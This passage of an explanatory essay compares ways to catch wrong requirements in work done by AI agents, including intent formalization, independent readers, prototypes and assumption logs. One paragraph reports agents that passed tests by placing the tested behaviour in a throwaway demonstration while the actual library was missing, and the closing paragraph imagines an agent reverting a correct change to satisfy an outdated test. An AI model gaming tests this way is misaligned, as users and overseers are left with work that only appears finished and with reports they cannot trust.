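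A third test comes closer to measuring judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

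Since the test used only moments when the researcher's choice was poor, Anthropic repeated it on 127 moments when the choice had been strong. There the models won only about 20% of the time. If 64% and 20% both apply to the best model, and p is the share of moments when the researcher is about to go wrong, the model wins half of all comparisons when

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.5

which gives p ≈ 0.68. A researcher would have to be going wrong about two-thirds of the time before the model's suggestions were better on the whole, and few can be that bad. The rise from 51% to 64% is still real evidence of improvement, because both models faced the same moments. It concerns the next step in an investigation that somebody had already decided to run, though, and the judge could use the way the session ended as a standard. A choice between two investigations rarely comes with such a standard, which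 makes it harder both to test and to train.

Anthropic also argues that taste may matter less than people think, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. If people only chose the direction, which is a small fraction of the work, each person could still direct far more research than before. In terms of the human-time formula, setting requirements and priorities would take up most of the remaining human hours.

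Anthropic's own experience is more mixed than that. In an earlier internal survey, most employees said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. As Claude wrote more code, human review became the new bottleneck, and that review is mostly verification. Staff also began to produce far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so there is more to choose between. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours go into reviewing and how many into choosing.

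## Ways to find a wrong requirement before the work is finished

Reading everything an agent produces in a long task takes too much time, and by the time a reader finds a wrong requirement, the agent has already built on it. People can look for requirements errors earlier with methods that need much less reading.

| Method | What goes in | Who judges | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
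| Intent formalization | The request, turned into tests or formal conditions | The user, who accepts or rejects each one | Double meanings | Readings that the system never considers |
| Independent reading | The request, without the work | The user, wherever two readings differ | One reader's wrong guesses | Misreadings that both readers share |
| Early use | A working part of the product | The user, doing her own job with it | Needs she couldn't state beforehand | Rare events and hidden faults |
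| Reading the plan and assumptions | The agent's plan and a list of its guesses | Someone who knows the subject | Wrong goals and priorities | Guesses the agent didn't notice making |

### Turning the request into tests

Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) defines the term as the automatic translation of an informal request into specifications that a computer can check. These range from a single test to a complete formal description from which software generates the program. A system called 3DGen produced complete descriptions for 20 network data formats, but it started from published standards, and the sales director has no such document. Tests suit her better because she can judge them without reading code.

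TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, generates tests for this purpose. For a request to "add up third-quarter sales", the method would work roughly as follows:

1. A language model writes several programs that could satisfy the request.
2. The system looks for an input on which the programs disagree. Suppose there are three invoices, for $100 on 15 July, $200 on 15 September and $400 on 15 October. Programs that add up July through September return $300, and programs that add up August through October return $600.
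3. The system shows the director the three invoices and asks whether the total should be $300. She can answer yes, no or undefined.
4. She answers no, so the system discards the programs that return $300 and keeps her answer as a test.

The director doesn't have to notice that "third quarter" has two meanings. She only has to recognise a wrong total.

In a study that Lahiri surveys, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it, and they found the work less tiring with it. The study was small and used benchmark problems. Lahiri also reports that conditions written by language models, such as "no number appears twice in the result", caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether the conditions match what a user wants.

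Step 2 works only if the programs disagree. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested whether they do on small programming tasks that earlier researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. One task, which was already unclear originally, asks for the largest value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and words. The models consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. If all the programs are based on the same wrong reading, the system finds no disagreement to ask about.

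Richter and Papadakis then simulated the whole conversation. GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten programs at a time, and another model answered its questions for the user. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Tasks | Unclear description | After questions | Original description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| Incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| Contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% |

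On the ambiguous tasks, asking questions recovered about 38% of the loss. Between 11% and 49.7% of tasks, depending on the set, ended with a wrong program and no question. Sometimes the programs disagreed only about a minor detail while sharing a larger mistake, so the system asked about the detail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer and more expensive model than GPT-4.1-mini, also often produced ten programs that agreed on a wrong answer.

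Writing more programs makes another reading more likely to appear, but the chance rises slowly. If a model reads "third quarter" as July through September 95% of the time, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten programs will all share that reading. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it takes about 300 identical programs to be 95% confident that any other reading has less than a 1% chance of appearing. For their 378 tasks, that would raise the cost with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from about $13 to $391.

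Having the model approach a request in a different way may reveal a wrong requirement better than repeating the request. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a task in which models wrote formal specifications by way of two different languages. Answers mostly agreed within each language, but the usual answer for what should happen when one of the inputs is an empty word differed between the two, which gave the user a specific decision to make. This is a single case, and the alternative reading had already appeared in a few of the direct attempts.

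*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes giving the user several answers at once, each labelled with its interpretation. The director would receive one report for July through September and another for August through October, without having to answer a question first. She would still need to compare them, and the model would still have to identify both readings.

### Asking someone else to read the request

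Another person can interpret the request independently. Suppose a colleague in finance reads the director's request, without seeing the agent's work, and writes down what the report should contain. If he writes August through October and the agent planned for July through September, the director needs to settle which period the report should cover. The colleague could instead write tests based on his reading, which the agent's report would then fail.

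The colleague must not see the agent's work first, because a separate test writer can pick up the builder's misreading from its code, explanations or tests (*Who Verifies the Builder?*, 2026). *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which model-written tests detected 25% of faults, but only about 14% when the models wrote the tests from faulty code.

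People will often want to use a second AI model instead of a colleague because it costs less. This works only if the two models don't tend to misread requests in the same way. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program. In the repeat, agents from five families of coding tools wrote the programs, and 48 passed an initial screening. Over a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times if their failures had been independent.

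Most of these shared failures came from a geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The specification was clear on this, so the mistake was an execution error. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity about how to measure an angle. Ron and colleagues trace these failures to programs by one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

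They also had every possible group of three programs vote on the answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million inputs to 131, but hardly any group was near that average. About 68% of the groups never failed, and the others failed about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419. Voting apparently removed the shared mistake when only one program in the group had made it, but had almost no effect when two had. Voting would presumably also fail if two of three models read the sales request as July through September.

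Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs gave 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 27% when all three came from the same model. Mixing models therefore helps, but their failures are still correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and when they are individually more accurate. A stronger model may therefore not be the best choice for checking another strong model's work.

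These are mostly shared mistakes on clear questions, and Nogueira and colleagues deliberately used unambiguous problems. Two other studies are closer to shared misreadings. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), GPT, Claude and Gemini received incomplete building instructions from a speaker who expected them to use the context. They chose the reading that the context suggested in 98%, 92.4% and 88.8% of cases, respectively. That reading was right in this experiment, but the result also suggests that models from different developers would agree when the most natural reading is wrong. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most models strongly favour one reading of an ambiguous sentence after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. Their readings vary more before that stage.

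Neither study measures how often two models misread the same request in the same harmful way, so there is no reliable estimate. Still, the evidence favours using a model from a different developer over a second copy of the same model. A person who knows the company's calendar is better still, because they have information that no model could get from the request.

A second reader can find an error in the request only if they know something that isn't in it. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes an agent that rebuilt an app from automatic recordings of the original. One screenshot had caught an animated counter mid-count, showing "104+", and the agent built a page that permanently shows "104+". Another agent with the same recordings might well make the same mistake. The paper reports only two cases of this kind, and they may have the same cause.

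### Letting the user try a working part

People sometimes leave out requirements they know. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which people had to pass on a complete set of instructions through a chat window, and they included everything only 34% of the time. A good question can recover a requirement that the user left out, but it helps less if the user hasn't discovered the need yet.

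A prototype, a rough version built to learn from and perhaps throw away, can reveal such needs. In staged delivery, the user receives finished parts one at a time and tries each before work on the next begins. Suppose the agent gives the director a first version of her reporting system that covers only the northern region. Using it to prepare for Monday's board call, she sees that northern sales have fallen by a fifth. She knows that nothing went wrong there, and then remembers that a large customer moved its head office south in September. The system has moved all of that customer's past sales to the southern region too.

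If someone had asked her in the first week how to treat a customer that changes region, she might reasonably have said that past sales should move with the customer, without foreseeing the false drop this creates. To answer correctly, she would have had to imagine such a customer and work out the effect on a report that didn't exist yet. With a working version, the case is already in the data and the program calculates the effect, so she only has to notice that the number is misleading. Using it for her real work also reveals requirements she would never have listed, such as being able to find the total while someone is waiting on the phone.

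Prototypes take less work to build with agents, so people can discard them more readily. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a developer who threw away all of an agent's code for one task after seeing the result: "The code it produced worked, but it was obviously the wrong approach."

Staged delivery also stops the agent from building on a mistake. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models 280 chains of 20 coding requests, with each request building on the code the agent had already written. The models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. That drop alone doesn't show that early mistakes damage later work, because an agent that gets each request right 95% of the time would complete only 36% of chains without any mistake. In a better comparison, which gave agents the same later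 request on different code, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on code with an undetected mistake than on the original developers' code.

Cuadron and Gupta told the agents when a request had failed, without saying why, and gave them one chance to repair it. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, and mistakes that the agents repaired no longer harmed later requests. For the two models they tested, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that the work was wrong. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct pieces of work lowered completion by at most 2 percentage points. However, the repairs broke earlier work in an extra 3 to 9 chains out of every 100.

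In this experiment, hidden tests replaced the user, so it measures the value of catching execution errors early. Requirements errors could do more damage, since an agent has less reason to doubt them. For either kind of error, another model is a poor judge of whether a finished part is right. Models asked whether code met its specification were correct 53% of the time. Lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, and strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

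A user can also be too easily satisfied, because she judges what she can see. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to build a reusable library and could run the tests while they worked. They passed by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration, while the library was unused or missing. A director who tried that demonstration would have approved it. A two-week trial also won't include the end of the fiscal year, or the day an employee leaves and should lose access to the figures. Someone has to stage these events or find the relevant requirements another way.

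### Reading the plan and the assumptions

An agent can write a plan and a log of its assumptions before building anything. The log lists each choice the agent made without instructions and the alternative it rejected, for example "third quarter means July through September, not a fiscal quarter". The order of work in the plan shows the agent's priorities. If the charts come first and the total comes in the second week, the director can see the problem in a minute.

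There seems to be no published measurement of how many requirements errors people find in this way. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests something related. After an agent has asked a client its questions, the researchers freeze the conversation and start two separate runs from it. One builds the software, and the other answers questions about what the client wants. A judge compares those answers with reference answers without looking at the software's test results. The runs are separate because a question such as "who may see the regional figures?" could alert the builder to a missing requirement. In practice, that alert would be useful. The director could ask the agent such questions herself, and a wrong answer would show her a misunderstanding before the agent writes any code.

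Like TiCoder's questions, the log misses alternatives the agent never considered. An agent that hasn't thought of fiscal quarters won't record its use of calendar quarters as an assumption. The director should therefore also compare the plan with a separate restatement of the request, and look for things that neither mentions.

### Where to spend one expert hour

Suppose an agent will build the director's reporting system over several weeks, and she has one hour to check it. If the finished program has about 50,000 lines and she can read 500 carefully in an hour, she would see 1% of it. A log of the agent's assumptions lets her choose what to look at. The figures in this table are invented to show the method, and the hours count people's time, including time spent correcting reports already sent.

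| Assumption in the log | Chance it is wrong | Hours to put right at the end | Expected hours saved | Minutes to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter is July–September | 30% | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Past sales move with a customer who changes region | 40% | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| All sales staff may see all regions | 20% | 40 | 8 | 25 |
| Charts use the company's colours | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Totals update overnight | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |

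A check's expected saving is the chance of an error multiplied by the time it would take to fix it late. The first four checks take 38 minutes and save about 20 hours. The last would save half an hour and take ten minutes of her time, but she can make that decision just as well when she sees the system running. The remaining 22 minutes are better spent on the order of the work and on what is missing from the log.

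Supplying a missing requirement early can help much more than supplying it later. In a timing experiment by Gulati and colleagues, supplying a missing goal a tenth of the way through a short tool-using task raised the success rate from 40% to 78%, while supplying it halfway through raised the rate only to 44%.

These gains apply only if the agent has the goal wrong and the director notices. If there is a 25% chance that the goal is wrong, and a 50% chance that she notices when it is, the early hour raises the success rate by 0.25 × 0.5 × 38, or about 4.8 points. The same hour halfway through raises it by 0.5 points. She may be more likely to spot the error halfway, when there is more to look at. Even if she were certain to spot it then, the early hour would be better as long as her chance of spotting it early was above about 11% (4/38).

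The calculation is different for software. On the code repairs in the same experiment, the gains were 40 points a tenth of the way through the work and 21 points halfway. A halfway review is therefore better if it makes the director about twice as likely to notice the problem, which a working prototype could plausibly do. On the simulated office tasks, neither timing helped.

All of this relies on success rates that count the best of three attempts in a small sample. It also assumes that a project of several weeks behaves like a short tool-using task, where a tenth of the work was usually a single action. In the longer project, the closest equivalent to that point is probably just before the agent starts building, not the end of the third day. But Claude Opus 4.6 noticed far fewer of the gaps in HiL-Bench when it had only the task description, so an agent that hasn't looked at anything will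 write a poor log. The agent should explore the invoices and old reports first, write its plan and log, and then wait for the director. She could also keep ten of her 60 minutes for the first working part.

### Misunderstood approvals, the cost of questions and changing needs

All of these methods rely on a person's judgment, and people approve specifications they haven't fully understood. Lahiri gives an example in which expert reviewers rated a formal specification as "strong". The specification was for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element in the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. An empty result always meets both conditions, so a program that always returns an empty result would pass.

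Lahiri and others have developed an automatic check for such gaps. It changes a correct result in several ways and measures the share of changed versions that the specification rejects. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3]. Suppose the changed versions are [ ], [2], [2, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. The approved specification rejects only the last two, so it scores 50%. Adding the condition that everything in both lists must appear in the result raises the score to 100%. However, the check needs a correct result to start from, which only the user can supply.

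The director has less training than those reviewers, so she should judge examples with actual numbers instead of formal conditions. Even with such examples, the developers in the TiCoder study were wrong 16% of the time. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) notes that a formal specification that a system derives from a request can also leave out something the user wanted but didn't write, and that comparing it with the request won't reveal the omission. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026) proposes an experiment to measure how well people can express what they want by refining tests, but so far the experiment is only a design.

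Each question also takes time. If an answer takes the director five minutes and a wrong guess would waste two hours of her time, a question is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess is above about 4%. But if the agent asked about all 100 open decisions in a system, answering would take her more than eight hours, and by the end she would probably be approving answers without reading them. Asking more questions doesn't guarantee better work either. In 100 sessions each on the simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more than the number, though the models differ in other ways too.

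An approval can also become out of date. The developers in the TiCoder study kept their approved tests to check later versions of the code, which protects a correct requirement from accidental changes. The director's test fails if the three invoices add up to $300. If a larger firm buys the company and switches it to the calendar year, $300 becomes the right answer, and the updated program fails her test. An agent told to make every test pass would change the program back to the old calendar, unless someone recorded why the test exists and who can withdraw it.
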